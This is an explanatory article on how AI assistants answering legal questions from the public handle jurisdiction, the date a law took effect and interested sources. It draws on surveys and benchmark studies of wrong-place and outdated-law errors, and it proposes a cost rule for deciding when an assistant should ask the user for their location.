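# How AI assistants should handle jurisdiction and interested sources when the public asks about the law

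## Legal questions to AI and what a correct answer needs

A legal-information assistant is an AI system that answers the public's questions about the law. Some are specialised products, but general chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini also answer questions about deposits, dismissals, debts and court dates. Most of the people asking are laypeople, who have no legal training and want help with a problem of their own. Law is difficult for these systems because each rule applies only in its jurisdiction, meaning the country, state, region or city whose law governs the matter, and legislatures and courts keep changing the rules. An assistant can therefore quote a real rule accurately and still give a wrong answer, because the rule applies somewhere else or is out of date.

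### How many people ask

The most careful count comes from a UK survey of 3,287 people by JUSTICE, a law reform charity, and the Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group. They ran it between December 2025 and January 2026 through Prolific, an online platform that recruits survey participants. JUSTICE's *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs* found that 233 of the 1,428 people who reported a legal dispute in the previous two years had used a chatbot for help, information or advice about it. That is 16.3% of those with a dispute and about 7% of everyone surveyed. Among people with a dispute, the share was 26% for those aged 18 to 24 and 10% for those aged 55 to 64. People who answer online surveys are probably more comfortable with digital tools than the general population, so the true figure may be somewhat lower.

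Only 6% of the 233 relied on the chatbot alone. The 233 used an average of 3.7 sources of help, compared with 1.9 for everyone else, but they were less likely to have consulted a solicitor (33.9% against 44.6%). Seventy-seven of them shared their conversations, which covered faulty goods, tenancy deposits, evictions, dismissal, debt collection and court procedure. The researchers did not assess whether the replies were correct, but the consumer group Which? has run its own tests of chatbot accuracy.

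Figures from elsewhere are higher and come from less neutral sources. Taylor (2026), in *Australians are getting into legal trouble, do they know the way out?*, reported a YouGov survey of 1,018 Australians in which 25% used AI tools when looking for legal information and 48% used a search engine. LawConnect, which commissioned the survey, runs a service that matches people with lawyers. Rev's *Survey*, a poll by a transcription company, reported that 65% of Americans have used a chatbot for legal purposes. That is hard to reconcile with Pew Research Center (2026), whose survey of 5,119 adults in February found that about four in ten use chatbots to search for information of any kind. Rev's measure is broader because it includes anyone who has ever used a chatbot for legal purposes, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole gap.

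Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sorted a sample of conversations and found that about 6% sought personal guidance, with law as one of nine domains. The count left out questions that ask only for objective information, including many legal questions, so it does not show how often people ask about the law.

### One question, three deadlines

Take a tenant who types: "My landlord has not returned my deposit. How long does he have?"

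In California, a landlord must return a tenant's deposit within 21 calendar days after the tenant moves out, under section 1950.5 of the Civil Code (copy hosted by the Santa Clara County Superior Court). In New York, the limit is 14 days under section 7-108 of the General Obligations Law, which the New York State Senate publishes as *Deposits made by tenants of non-rent stabilized dwelling units*. That section also requires an itemized statement of anything the landlord keeps, and a landlord who misses the deadline forfeits the right to keep any of the money. In Texas, the landlord has until the 30th day after the tenant surrenders the premises, under section 92.103 of the Property Code, reproduced in Justia's *Obligation to Refund* (2024).

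All three answers are correct, but only one applies to any given tenant, and relying on either of the others can do harm. A tenant in Buffalo who believes the Texas figure waits sixteen days past the New York deadline, while a tenant in Houston who believes the New York figure accuses a landlord who is not yet late. None of the three deadlines applies to the British user quoted in JUSTICE's *One in six people with a legal problem turning to AI* (2026), whose landlord was "claiming for all of my deposit".

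Knowing the state narrows the answer, but the answer also depends on facts that the tenant's two sentences don't include. The Texas deadline applies "except as provided by Section 92.107", which concerns tenants who never gave the landlord a forwarding address in writing. For a shop rather than a home, the Texas deadline is 60 days under the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 3190*. New York's 14-day rule does not apply to some dwellings, including assisted living and certain retirement communities.

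### The law and the texts about it

Lawyers separate primary sources from secondary ones. A primary source is the law itself: a statute, a regulation or a court decision. The three code sections are primary sources, and so is *Cohen v Abruzzo*, published by the New York State Courts, in which an appellate court treated the 14-day rule as a condition that a landlord must meet before using a deposit to pay for damage. A secondary source explains the law, and its publisher may be anyone from a court to an anonymous website. The California Courts' *Guide to security deposits in California* is about as good as secondary sources get. Where it links to a statute, it warns that the text "is written for lawyers and may be hard to understand", which is why laypeople need secondary sources. They also need to judge a source's authority, which is how far it can be relied on to state the law, given who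 issued it and what kind of text it is.

A single flat can also be subject to national, state and local rules. Texas state law doesn't limit the size of a deposit, but FindLaw points out that a city ordinance may, so a correct statement of state law can still be incomplete for a tenant in a particular city.

Finally, a statute can have several versions. In its provision on landlords who miss the deadline, the Texas bill on commercial leases shows the old "30th" in brackets, as deleted text, beside the new "60th". In New York, rent-stabilized apartments (those whose rents the law regulates) have their own section, 7-107, also with a 14-day deadline. The New York State Senate's *Deposits made by tenants of rent stabilized dwelling units* (2025) gives the section's most recent revision as 21 November 2025. According to a guide from the company Tellus, the section applies these rules to apartments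 whose lease or renewal was signed on or after 15 November 2025, but the section itself contains no such condition. Tellus may still be right, because start dates often appear in the act that changed the law and not in the code. Somebody who reads only the current official text can therefore miss the fact that decides the case.

### How an assistant arrives at an answer

An AI assistant is built on a language model. Developers train the model on a very large body of text by having it repeatedly predict the next fragment of a word and adjusting its internal numbers to improve the predictions. A rule that appears on many pages strongly affects those numbers, but they don't reliably record which page stated the rule, who published it or when. They also contain nothing published after the training text was collected. For the deposit question, 14, 21 and 30 days are all plausible continuations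 because all three are common on American web pages. A mention of Dallas makes 30 more likely. If the question doesn't name a place, the model may ask for one, list several states, or give the figure that its training made most likely.

Many assistants also retrieve documents when a user asks a question. The software turns the tenant's words into a search query, sends it to a search engine or a private index, and gives the model the top-ranked passages along with the question. The model then writes its reply from those passages and from what it learned in training, and the reply may not show which of the two the number came from.

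Retrieval helps with repealed law because it can bring in current text, and it gives the reader a source to click on. But the jurisdiction can get lost. If the query names no state, the ranking has no basis for favoring the right one. Retrieval systems also commonly split long pages into short passages, and a passage of a statute seldom names its jurisdiction. On Justia's page, "Texas" appears in the headings, but the sentence that sets the 30-day deadline mentions only "the landlord" and "the tenant". Without the heading, a reader can't tell which state's law it is.

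The pages a search returns matter just as much. *AI Overviews in Legal (Australia, 2026)*, by the marketing agency Digital Nomads HQ, examined the sources behind Google's AI-written summaries. The agency has an obvious stake in the subject, but its data are among the few on this question. Of 6,466 Australian legal searches sampled, 48.8% returned such a summary, and the leading sources were government Legal Aid sites, threads on the discussion site Reddit, and a US legal directory. Legal Aid is a sensible source. A Reddit thread has almost no authority, and a US directory is an odd basis for answering an Australian, although its presence does not prove that any given answer was wrong.

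### Four checks

To answer the deposit question correctly, an assistant has to check four things. The rule must come from the place where the flat is. It must have been in force (legally binding) on the fact date, which is the date of the event that decides which version of the rule applies. That might be the day the tenant moved out or the day they signed the lease. The source must have enough authority to state the law. The assistant must also know the source interest, meaning what the publisher of the page stands to gain from what the reader does next.

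These checks are separate because an answer can pass any three and fail the fourth. If an assistant gives the Buffalo tenant the current wording of section 92.103 of the Texas code from an official site, only the place is wrong. If it gives the current section 7-107 to a New Yorker who left a rent-stabilized apartment in October 2025, the state, the authority and the publisher are all right, but the rule did not govern that tenancy if Tellus has the start date right.

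Get Deposit Back's *New York Tenant Rights* lacks only authority. The page covers the right state and current law, and it links to the official text of section 7-108. But it gives landlords 14 days to return a deposit in New York City and 30 days elsewhere in the state, a distinction the statute does not make. The error can hardly be self-serving, since it hurts the tenants the site is meant for. No one should rely on the page for a statement of New York law, and an assistant that retrieved it would have a fluent, specific and wrong answer for Buffalo.

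Source interest is the subtlest of the four because interested sources often state the rule correctly. The law firm Castelblanco, which gains if a tenant calls, gives California's deadline as 21 days. So does the California Apartment Association's *Security Deposits*, written for owners. In Texas, Lone Star Land Law's *Security Deposits in Texas Residential Leases* warns property investors that an aggrieved tenant can sue at no cost, but it also explains the forwarding-address exception, which a Texas tenant needs to know. An assistant that rejected every interested page would therefore lose good information. The risk is that a source's interest will slant what surrounds the rule, such as how reasonable the deductions sound or whether the suggested next step is a letter or a lawyer. (Whether an assistant may recommend a next step at all depends partly on how the law distinguishes information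 from advice.) Readers can allow for that slant if they know who the source is.

These errors differ from the invented case, the fault for which legal AI is best known. The Law Reporters' *Justice by Chatbot* describes a woman representing herself whom a judge criticised for citing decisions that did not exist. It also cites a database, kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin, that records nearly 1,000 reprimands by US judges of lawyers and litigants for improper use of AI in court filings. An invented case is a serious matter, but anyone who looks it up will fail to find it. Looking up a real rule from the wrong state will not expose the error. Thomson Reuters, in guidance on self-represented litigants, expects them to verify what an AI tool gives them and to consult official court rules and resources. But the Buffalo tenant who looks up section 92.103 will find it, with the same 30 days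 the assistant gave.

### Why laypeople are exposed

A lawyer who heard the deposit question would first ask where the flat is. Laypeople do not know that the answer depends first on location, and then on the type of tenancy and a forwarding address. Many do not realise they have a legal question. Taylor reported that 61% of renters or landlords in the Australian survey had not recognised their situation as a legal matter at the time. People who do give a location may give one that is too broad. For example, JUSTICE published a prompt for a chatbot to act as "a senior UK family law solicitor", but England and Wales, Scotland and Northern Ireland each have their own family law.

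Laypeople also can't easily tell when an AI has given them a foreign or repealed rule, because it reads like a valid one. Lawyers see the results when clients arrive with their minds made up. *More lawyers tackle client AI use before beginning work* (Robert, 2026) cites an employment lawyer in Ontario whose clients want to bring legally invalid claims because of what AI told them.

The answer an AI assistant gives can depend on whether the user knows what to ask. *UK justice charity warns against taking AI's advice on law firms* (So, 2026) reports a small test in which the founder of the charity Blind Justice UK asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to recommend solicitors. All three put a firm that the regulator had penalised at the top of their lists for Doncaster, and for Maidenhead Claude suggested a firm that the regulator had closed seven months earlier. The chatbots had drawn on Google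 listings and review sites, but they supplied disciplinary history when the founder asked for it specifically. The test involved only a handful of queries, and they were about lawyers rather than the law. Still, the tenant with the missing deposit has the same problem, because the information exists but only someone who already half knows the answer would think to ask for it.

The usual safeguard against an AI's errors is a professional who catches them, but some users don't have one. Anthropic found that some people told Claude they had turned to AI because they could not get or afford professional help.

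## Finding out which place's law applies

An assistant first has to work out which place's law applies, because until then it can't look up the current rule or judge a source. (Lawyers also use "jurisdiction" to mean a court's power to hear a case, which is a separate matter.) The answer usually depends on a fact about the dispute, such as where the flat is, where the employee does the work or where the accident happened. The tenant who asked about the deposit didn't say where the flat was.

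Software can also guess the relevant place from the language of the question, the device's location as estimated from its internet address, or the home listed in the user's account profile. Each guess is reasonable but can be wrong.

A London resident who lets a flat in Edinburgh might ask how much notice to give the tenant. The question is in English and the user's phone and home are both in London, which all suggest English law, but Scottish law governs the tenancy. Ryan and Hardie, law lecturers at the Open University in Britain, point out in *We asked ChatGPT for legal advice* that the law on renting a house in Wales differs from the law in England, Scotland and Northern Ireland.

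When a student from Chengdu who rents in Buffalo asks in Chinese about their rental deposit, the phone and home address correctly point to New York, and only the language suggests China.

A programmer might work from home in Houston for a company in New York. If she asks about unpaid wages, Texas law will usually apply because she does the work there, whatever address is on her payslip. But her contract may specify New York law for some other disputes, and income tax has its own rules. She may need the law of both states in one conversation, so an assistant that stores "Texas" in her profile and applies it to every question will sometimes be wrong.

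### What models assume when nobody names a place

*Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (Wang and Suresh, 2026) is the most detailed test of language as a stand-in for place. Wang and Suresh wrote 60 short prompts on public rules and services, such as "Minimum wage setting mechanisms" and "Unemployment insurance and its coverage", and removed every country name, statute, agency and local term. A bilingual researcher prepared each prompt in English and Chinese.

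Seven models answered every prompt, four from American companies (Llama-3.1-8B, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash) and three from Chinese companies (Qwen3-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and DeepSeek-Chat). They did so under three conditions that varied the system prompt, the standing instruction a developer places before the user's message. One condition added no instruction, one asked the model to be a helpful assistant and answer directly and concisely, and one told it to give only one answer. One bilingual annotator labelled all 2,520 responses by hand according to which country's rules they used. A second person relabelled 150 of them and agreed with the first on 83.3%.

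Wang and Suresh report most of their results separately for the American and the Chinese models. Pooling the two groups gives the following percentages, with 420 responses in each row.

| System prompt | Language | US law | Chinese law | Another single place | Several places | No particular place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | English | 23.6 | 3.6 | 1.2 | 46.2 | 25.5 |
| None added | Chinese | 1.0 | 51.0 | 0.2 | 12.4 | 35.5 |
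| Helpful assistant | English | 25.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 28.1 | 45.2 |
| Helpful assistant | Chinese | 1.4 | 45.2 | 0.2 | 9.5 | 43.6 |
| Only one answer | English | 74.5 | 0.7 | 16.0 | 0.5 | 8.3 |
| Only one answer | Chinese | 2.4 | 53.3 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 42.9 |

When the models had to give one answer, 74.5% of the English-language responses used US law and 53.3% of the Chinese-language responses used Chinese law. Without that instruction, more than 70% of the English responses compared countries or stayed general, but about half of the Chinese responses still used Chinese law. So the student in Buffalo risks getting Chinese law even in an ordinary chat, while someone writing in English risks getting US law mainly when the model is pushed to give one answer. A product that has room for only a sentence or two, such as a voice assistant, might well have that effect.

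Under each system prompt, all seven models were more likely to apply Chinese law when the input was in Chinese and US law when it was in English. The developer's nationality does not explain this pattern. Under the one-answer instruction, the Chinese models used US law for 81.1% of the English prompts, more than the American models did (69.6%). Wang and Suresh suspect the cause is the training text, since English pages about income tax or labor unions are so often about American institutions. They note that their design cannot separate this from other causes, such as the wording of the translations or hidden instructions that the providers add.

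The paper lists other limits too. The study covers only two languages, and it measured what models wrote, not whether anyone noticed or acted on a wrong answer. The prompts are bare noun phrases, whereas a person with a problem often mentions a city, a currency or an agency, so the test is probably harder than real use. The labels also have no category for asking where the user is, so the study can't show how often models did this, though it is the most sensible response.

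Most of the models tested are small or old. Llama-3.1-8B and the two Qwen models are small enough for the researchers to run themselves, Haiku and Flash are their makers' lighter models, and OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5.4. The percentages may not apply to the strongest current models. The direction of the effect is more likely to apply, because it was the same in every model tested.

### American law for people who are not in America

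In *ChatGPT, I Have a Legal Question?*, Ryan and Hardie tested ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4, Bing Chat and Google Bard in 2023 with six questions like those their law clinic receives. Of the 24 first answers, 42% were too generic to be useful, 25% were wrong in law, 21% used the wrong jurisdiction (usually the United States) and 13% were correct. Around half of the May answers defaulted to American law. This was less common by October, when they asked the last three questions, and some answers from both versions of ChatGPT included a note that the law depends on the country.

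One question came from a woman who had lost her job because she was pregnant. Bing suggested speaking to an "attorney" and filing a lawsuit, and three of its six references were American. In England at the time, she had three months to bring a claim and had to contact Acas, the public conciliation service, first. ChatGPT 4 also began with American law, but it gave the English time limit and the Acas requirement once the researchers asked whether any English law covered the problem. When asked about a faulty washing machine, Bard recommended complaining to a "Consumer Protection Agency", which does not exist in the UK, and it repeated the advice even after the researchers asked about English law.

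Those chatbots are now out of date, and the sample was very small. The best evidence on more recent models comes from *WildSEEK* (Ceron, Baumann and colleagues, 2026), which collected 3,077 queries that real users had typed into chatbots and put them to GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Sonnet 4.6. An answer failed if it defaulted to American laws, institutions or norms when nothing in the query indicated a place. Without web search, 9.13% of answers failed.

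That is much lower than the 2023 figure, but the two are hardly comparable. Only 247 of the queries concern law, and a question about which foods are high in protein gives a model little opportunity to assume a country. The rate on legal questions alone could be much higher. An LLM judge (a language model that marks another model's answers) scored the responses and probably missed some failures, since its recall against human labels was 0.75.

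Wang and Suresh cite a report in a Canadian business magazine about accountants who spent the 2026 tax season correcting AI guidance that had defaulted to US tax rules for their Canadian clients.

An AI assistant that knows which country a user is in may still need to know which part, because laws can differ within a country. In September 2025 the consumer group Which? put 40 questions to six AI tools, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot, from a computer with a UK internet address. The tools could have detected from the address that the user was in the UK, but not which UK nation's law applied. Laughlin reports in *Can you trust AI?* that the tools commonly missed differences between the UK regions, particularly on legal questions. Which? published no count for this error, so its exact frequency is unknown.

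The 2023 chatbots had the same weakness. ChatGPT 4 referred to "the law of the UK" in five of its six answers, including the one on divorce, although Scotland has its own divorce law. Which? advises users to specify England and Wales, or Scotland, in the question. This is good advice, but people who don't know that the laws differ may not think to do it.

### Naming the place helps less than one would hope

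In *Place Matters*, Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025) took 100 legal problems from Reddit, removed clues about where they had happened, and set each one in Los Angeles, London and Sydney. They asked three models from late 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) to answer each problem and summarise a law that supported the answer. Two lawyers then compared the summaries with the legal texts. The error rate was 45% for Los Angeles, 55% for London and 61% for Sydney.

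These figures include errors the lawyers marked as minor, such as a Los Angeles answer that gave the correct 21 days for returning a deposit but cited subsection (g) of section 1950.5 instead of subsection (h). Counting only serious errors, the rates were 24%, 37% and 46%, so the gap between the cities is wider.

The models did worse on a state law than on a national one. They got the Fair Work Act, which applies across Australia, wrong 39.4% of the time. They cited the Residential Tenancies Act, which applies only in New South Wales, 32 times and made an error every time they summarised it. Curran and colleagues think models do worse on smaller jurisdictions because people have written less about them online, but they had no access to the training data and could not check. The error rates come from models that are now two years old, but the explanation, if right, would apply to any model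 that learns from web text.

An assistant asked about a named place can also give an answer that is correct for another place instead. Feng (2026), in *Right Number, Wrong State?*, tested this with Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, whose income limits differ by state. Feng asked twice for three exactly defined limits (for pregnant women, infants and parents) in each of the 50 states and the District of Columbia, a total of 153 items. GPT-5.6 Sol gave another state's current figure both times for 25 items, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so for 10. For infants in New Mexico, GPT-5.6 Sol gave 405% of the federal poverty level, which is New York's limit.

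These swaps are hard to count because one state's outdated figure can match another state's current one. Claude put Oklahoma's limit for parents at 41%, which is Iowa's current figure but was also Oklahoma's in 2018, so the answer may have been an old Oklahoma figure. Feng therefore compared each wrong answer with the state's own figures back to 2018 before counting it as a swap. Without this check, the counts would have been 47 for GPT and 37 for Claude. Under the strictest check, they fall to 15 and 8.

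The study covers one policy area and one wording of the question. The models had no web search and little or no room to reason, so an ordinary chatbot session might do better. But the result shows that an assistant can ask which state the user means, get a clear reply, and still give a different state's number from memory. *CrossLex* (2026) tests for the same confusion across China, California and Germany.

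### Four ways to respond

When a user doesn't name a place, an assistant can ask for one, answer with a scope statement (a line giving the place and date the answer covers), compare the law in several places, or assume a place without telling the user.

Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant*, discuss a case similar to the deposit question, in which a tenant whose landlord won't repair the heating asks how many days there are to file a claim. They wrote three possible replies. The first says tenants "generally" have 30 days, and they fail it because the figure isn't tied to any particular place. The second declines to give legal advice, and they fail it because it withholds information that would be safe to give. The third, which they approve, asks for the location and the date the tenant gave notice before stating any deadline,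 but it doesn't hold everything back until the tenant replies. It explains that the deadline depends on the place and offers to describe the usual steps for requesting a repair.

Comparing the law in different places works when only a few places could apply. If a tenant mentions only "the UK", an answer can cover each of the four nations in a line. But if the tenant names no place, the law could be that of any American state or any other country, and a list of California, New York and Texas helps only people who rent in one of them. Wang and Suresh warn that long comparisons are hard to read. They would have the assistant ask where the tenant lives or state the assumed place at the start of the answer, and they keep a brief comparison for systems that must reply before the place is known.

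Assuming a jurisdiction without saying so produces the most readable answer and requires nothing from the user up front. It has little else to recommend it, because a layperson can't tell that the assistant chose a jurisdiction.

### When a question is worth its cost

Asking every time would be tiresome, so an assistant needs a rule. A simple one compares two quantities. Let *p* be the chance that the place the assistant would otherwise assume is wrong, *H* the harm if the user relies on the wrong place's law, and *c* the cost of one more question. The assistant should ask when

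*p* × *H* > *c*.

The cost *c* has two parts: the user's time, and the risk that the user gives up and leaves with nothing. Suppose that replying takes 25 cents' worth of time, that one user in twenty leaves when asked, and that an answer is worth $20 to the user. Then *c* = 0.25 + 0.05 × 20 = $1.25. (These figures and the ones below are illustrative.)

Suppose an American tenant in an unknown state asks the deposit question, and the assistant would assume California. Most American tenants live elsewhere, so let *p* be 0.8. Most people who get a wrong deadline will lose little or nothing, but a few will lose a good part of the deposit, so let the average harm *H* be $40. Then *p* × *H* is $32, far more than $1.25, and the assistant should ask. The break-even point is *p* = 1.25/40, or about 3%, so an assistant that would otherwise assume silently should ask unless it is about 97% sure of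 the state.

Stating which jurisdiction an answer covers reduces the expected harm, because some readers will see that the answer doesn't apply to them. If 80% of readers in other jurisdictions notice, a fifth of the expected harm remains, and the assistant should ask where the user is only when that remainder exceeds *c*.

| Question | *p* | *H* | Expected harm, silent assumption | Expected harm, scope statement | Best response |
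|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is a security deposit? | 0.8 | $1 | $0.80 | $0.16 | Just answer |
| Can the landlord charge me for repainting? | 0.8 | $5 | $4.00 | $0.80 | Scope statement |
| How long does the landlord have to return my deposit? | 0.8 | $40 | $32.00 | $6.40 | Ask |
| How long do I have to appeal my eviction? (The user mentioned Houston earlier.) | 0.02 | $5,000 | $100.00 | $20.00 | Ask, to confirm |

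The eviction row is the least intuitive. The assistant is 98% sure of the state but should still check, because someone who misses an appeal deadline can lose their home.

Taranukhin and Shwartz designed three risk levels for marking legal answers, which an assistant could use during a conversation, when it cannot estimate harm in dollars. High risk covers deadlines, choice of court, eligibility, custody, loss of housing, detention and immigration status. Medium risk covers statements that may affect planning or the preparation of documents, and low risk covers background that is unlikely to change what the user does. A developer could have the assistant ask about jurisdiction at high risk, state the scope of its answer at medium risk, and just answer at low risk.

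The 80% is the least certain number in the calculation, and it depends on how the assistant writes the scope statement. Fewer readers will notice the statement at the end of a long answer than at the start. Most tenants will understand "for homes in Texas" but not "under section 92.103". The statement should also mention the fact that determines which place's law applies. The London landlord will realize the answer doesn't apply if it says "if the flat is in England", but not if it says "if you live in England".

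### Whether questions drive people away

Developers can fairly object that people come to a chatbot for an answer, and some will leave if they get a question. Wang and Suresh accept that frequent questions add friction and may be hardest on newcomers who don't yet know a country's official terms.

Under the rule above, this objection holds only if enough users leave when asked for their state. For the deposit deadline, a scope statement leaves $6.40 of expected harm, while asking costs 25 cents plus $20 times the share of users who leave. The two are equal when that share is about 31%, and it seems unlikely that nearly a third of tenants would abandon the conversation rather than name their state. For the repainting question, the break-even share is under 3%, so the objection probably holds there. Companies running these assistants could measure how many people actually leave, and Wang and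 Suresh call for studies with users to find out.

The way an assistant asks should matter as well. *LexPilot* (2026), a benchmark for consultations with laypeople in Chinese civil cases, includes a prompt that tells the model to ask only when a missing fact makes the legal reasoning difficult. The model must then name one key point, explain briefly why it matters to the outcome, and ask one clear question. The prompt strictly forbids checking several points at once. For the deposit, that might be: "Which state is the flat in? The deadline is 14 days in New York and 30 in Texas." The question is about the flat and not about the user, for the sake of people like the London landlord, and it avoids the word "jurisdiction". (Whether asking for such facts turns legal information into legal advice depends on the rules about unauthorized practice.)

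Current models may be more likely to ask too few questions, or the wrong ones, than too many. *DLawBench* (2026) scores models on multi-turn legal consultations. In its Chinese-law part, GPT-5.5 scored 0.898 for covering the facts but 0.635 for inquiry, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.824 and 0.414.

### Retrieval can lose the place again

Even after the tenant replies "Texas", the assistant may retrieve the wrong state's law. The search query may leave out "Texas" if the word came up only in an earlier message. Including it may not be enough, because many search indexes compare meanings. They convert the query and every stored passage into lists of numbers, then rank the passages by how close their lists are to the query's. Passages about deposit deadlines in fifty states mean nearly the same thing, so their scores are similar, and one place name in the query may barely separate them, especially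 if a passage doesn't name its state. A clear Californian guide can then outrank the terse Texas statute, and the model writes that a Texas landlord has 21 days, with a link to a real and respectable page.

Web search did not fix the American default in WildSEEK. The failure rate was 13.13% with search and 9.13% without it, and only the Gemini model improved significantly. Ceron and colleagues counted failures on queries that gave no place, and Feng named the place but gave the models no search, so neither study shows how often search goes wrong after the user has named a state. Taranukhin and Shwartz point to published audits in which legal research tools with retrieval still made false claims or cited sources that didn't support them.

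The obvious remedy is to filter by place. The developer labels every document with the jurisdiction whose law it describes, and the software discards documents with the wrong label before it ranks the rest. Taranukhin and Shwartz recommend indexing legal sources by jurisdiction, date, type and court rank. If the labels are right, a Texas filter excludes the Californian guide and near-identical passages from other states, however well they match the query.

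The label has to record which place's law a page describes. The publisher's address is a poor guide to that, since a Dallas law firm may write about New York law. A page that lists the deadlines of all fifty states needs a separate label for each passage.

Laws from several levels of government can also apply in one place. A filter that admits only Texas state law would hide federal law and any city ordinance that may limit the size of a deposit. A tenant in Sydney who has been dismissed from a job needs New South Wales law for the tenancy and national law for the dismissal. For British users, a "UK" label is too broad for renting, while an "England" label could exclude consumer statutes that cover the whole UK. The filter therefore has to admit law from the chosen place, the larger places that contain it, and any city or county the user has named.

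Even a perfect place filter can't choose between two rules from the same place. In another example from Taranukhin and Shwartz, someone has lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether there are 30 days to appeal. Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 4(a)(1)(A) gives 30 days in ordinary civil cases, but Rule 4(a)(1)(B) gives 60 when a federal agency is a party. Both rules would carry the same jurisdiction label. If the search returns only the 30-day rule, the answer will be wrong even though the jurisdiction is right and the citation is real. The Texas deadlines of 30 days for a home and 60 for a shop can cause the same error.

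A filter also doesn't change what the model learned in training. When a filtered search finds little, as is likely for a small jurisdiction, the model may fill the gap from memory, where Feng found other states' figures. The assistant should tell the user that it found no source for that place. Taranukhin and Shwartz also propose that, before answering, the system list each claim that could affect what the user does, attach a source to each, and remove or narrow any claim its source doesn't support. As part of that check, the system can compare the place on each source's label with the place of the dispute.

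None of this helps if the assistant starts with the wrong place. If it sets the filter from the location of the London landlord's phone, the search will return English law that is accurate, current and official, and every source will pass the check.

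## Checking that the law was in force on the relevant date

A source from the right jurisdiction can still give the wrong rule, because the rule may have ended before the events in question or taken effect after them. To check this, an assistant needs to know when each version of the rule was in force and when the events happened.

### Why the newest text is not always the right one

Legislatures often pass a law on one day and bring it into force on another, called the effective date. Nobody has to follow the new law before that date, even though anyone can read it. British lawyers call a law's coming into force "commencement". According to *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, the help page of the official UK database legislation.gov.uk, either the law itself or a separate order may set the date.

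Each amendment creates a new version of the section it changes, usually under the same number. Cymbler, Guez and Fabre (2026), in *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG*, counted 94 versions of article 81 of the French tax code, which covers tax-exempt income, and an average of 5.69 versions per article across the code.

The law in force when the events happened usually governs a dispute, even if the person asks about it years later. For example, France's standard corporate tax rate was 33⅓% in 2018, then fell in steps to 25% in 2022. A company disputing its 2018 tax bill today needs the 33⅓% rate, even though the current code gives 25%. New law does not normally apply to earlier events, a principle lawyers call non-retroactivity.

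There are exceptions. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) mentions newer provisions that apply to earlier events because they fill a gap in the old law or better protect the parties' rights. A new law may also have its own starting rule. If Tellus is right, for example, New York's section on rent-stabilized apartments covers only leases signed or renewed from 15 November 2025.

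A dispute can also involve several events. In one example from Huang and colleagues, someone gave a guarantee in 2016, a new statutory framework arrived in 2021, and the case came to court in 2023. A database can supply the right text only after somebody decides which event's date matters. *Deterministic Legal Agents* (2025) describes a legal database that AI agents can query. The database returns the version of a law that was valid on a given date, but it does not determine whether that version governs the case.

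### Two opposite errors

An assistant can apply an old rule after a new one has replaced it, or apply a new rule to events that came before it. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) gives examples of both from German law.

In the first, a tenant receives notice from the landlord on 10 February 2025. The tenant can't find another home and emails an objection on grounds of hardship on 20 February. The landlord answers that an objection needs a letter signed by hand. That was the rule in section 574b of the German Civil Code until the end of 2024. Since 1 January 2025 the section has required only "text form", meaning a readable statement on a durable medium that names the sender. An email meets that requirement, so the objection is valid. A model trained only on the old version would wrongly confirm the landlord's claim, and a tenant who believed it might give up the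 home.

The relevant date here is the day the tenant objected. If the notice had arrived in December 2024 and the tenant had emailed the objection in January, the email would be valid by the same reasoning, even though the old rule was in force when the notice arrived.

In the second example, a police officer stopped a driver on 3 March 2017. The driver smelled of alcohol, and the officer ordered a blood sample without asking the judge on duty. The order was unlawful, because the exception that lets police do this for certain traffic offences only took effect on 24 August 2017. A model that applied the current code would tell the driver that the officer had acted lawfully.

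Always using the newest text would give the tenant the right answer and the driver the wrong one.

Documented cases of laypeople receiving repealed law or an old figure from an AI system are hard to find. Charlotin's database of AI errors in court filings has a category called "Outdated Advice", which Pfefferkorn describes as covering reliance on cases that courts have since overturned. One entry, from Texas in August 2025, includes an overturned case, but it came from a lawyer, whose filing also contained invented citations and false quotes. Court records are also a poor place to look for this error, because a tenant who gives up after reading an old rule never files anything. The outdated Oklahoma income limit that Feng identified is the sort of figure a layperson might receive, but it came from a test. Tests are therefore the main evidence on how often assistants use law that was not in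 force on the relevant date.

### Memory, web search and dated law compared

Prior and colleagues had a language model write 697 questions with answers from successive versions of six German statutes on civil law, criminal procedure, tax procedure, income tax, building and commerce. Two senior law students and a qualified lawyer checked every question and answer and kept 312 pairs, rejecting questions where the amendment was only editorial or both versions led to the same result.

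Of the 312 questions, 115 depend on amendments made after November 2024, by which time the training text of the tested models had ended. Another 113 require an older version of one provision. The remaining 84 require several provisions, at least one in an older version. One of these concerns an auditor's negligence in March 2020, when the law capped damages at €1 million rather than today's €1.5 million.

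The models answered from memory, with web search, or with one of two retrieval systems that returned only law in force on the date in the question. One of these systems searched for passages by meaning, and the other let the model pick sections from the statute's table of contents. An LLM judge graded each answer on its outcome, reasoning, legal basis and the version of the law it used. On a sample of 192 answers, the judge agreed closely with a legal expert, especially about outcomes.

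The table gives the percentage of answers with full marks, leaving out the questions that need several provisions.

| Law needed | Model | Marked for | Memory | Web search | Date filter, search by meaning | Date filter, table of contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amended after training | ChatGPT-5.1 | Outcome | 40 | 47 | 83 | 83 |
| | | Version | 14 | 17 | 75 | 73 |
| Amended after training | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Outcome | 24 | 63 | 87 | 83 |
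| | | Version | 5 | 56 | 70 | 71 |
| Older version | ChatGPT-5.2 | Outcome | 50 | 47 | 73 | 73 |
| | | Version | 35 | 45 | 56 | 48 |
| Older version | Claude Opus 4.5 | Outcome | 35 | 64 | 79 | 81 |
| | | Version | 15 | 63 | 73 | 68 |
| Older version | DeepSeek v3.2 | Outcome | 37 | 40 | 50 | 44 |
| | | Version | 12 | 15 | 48 | 47 |

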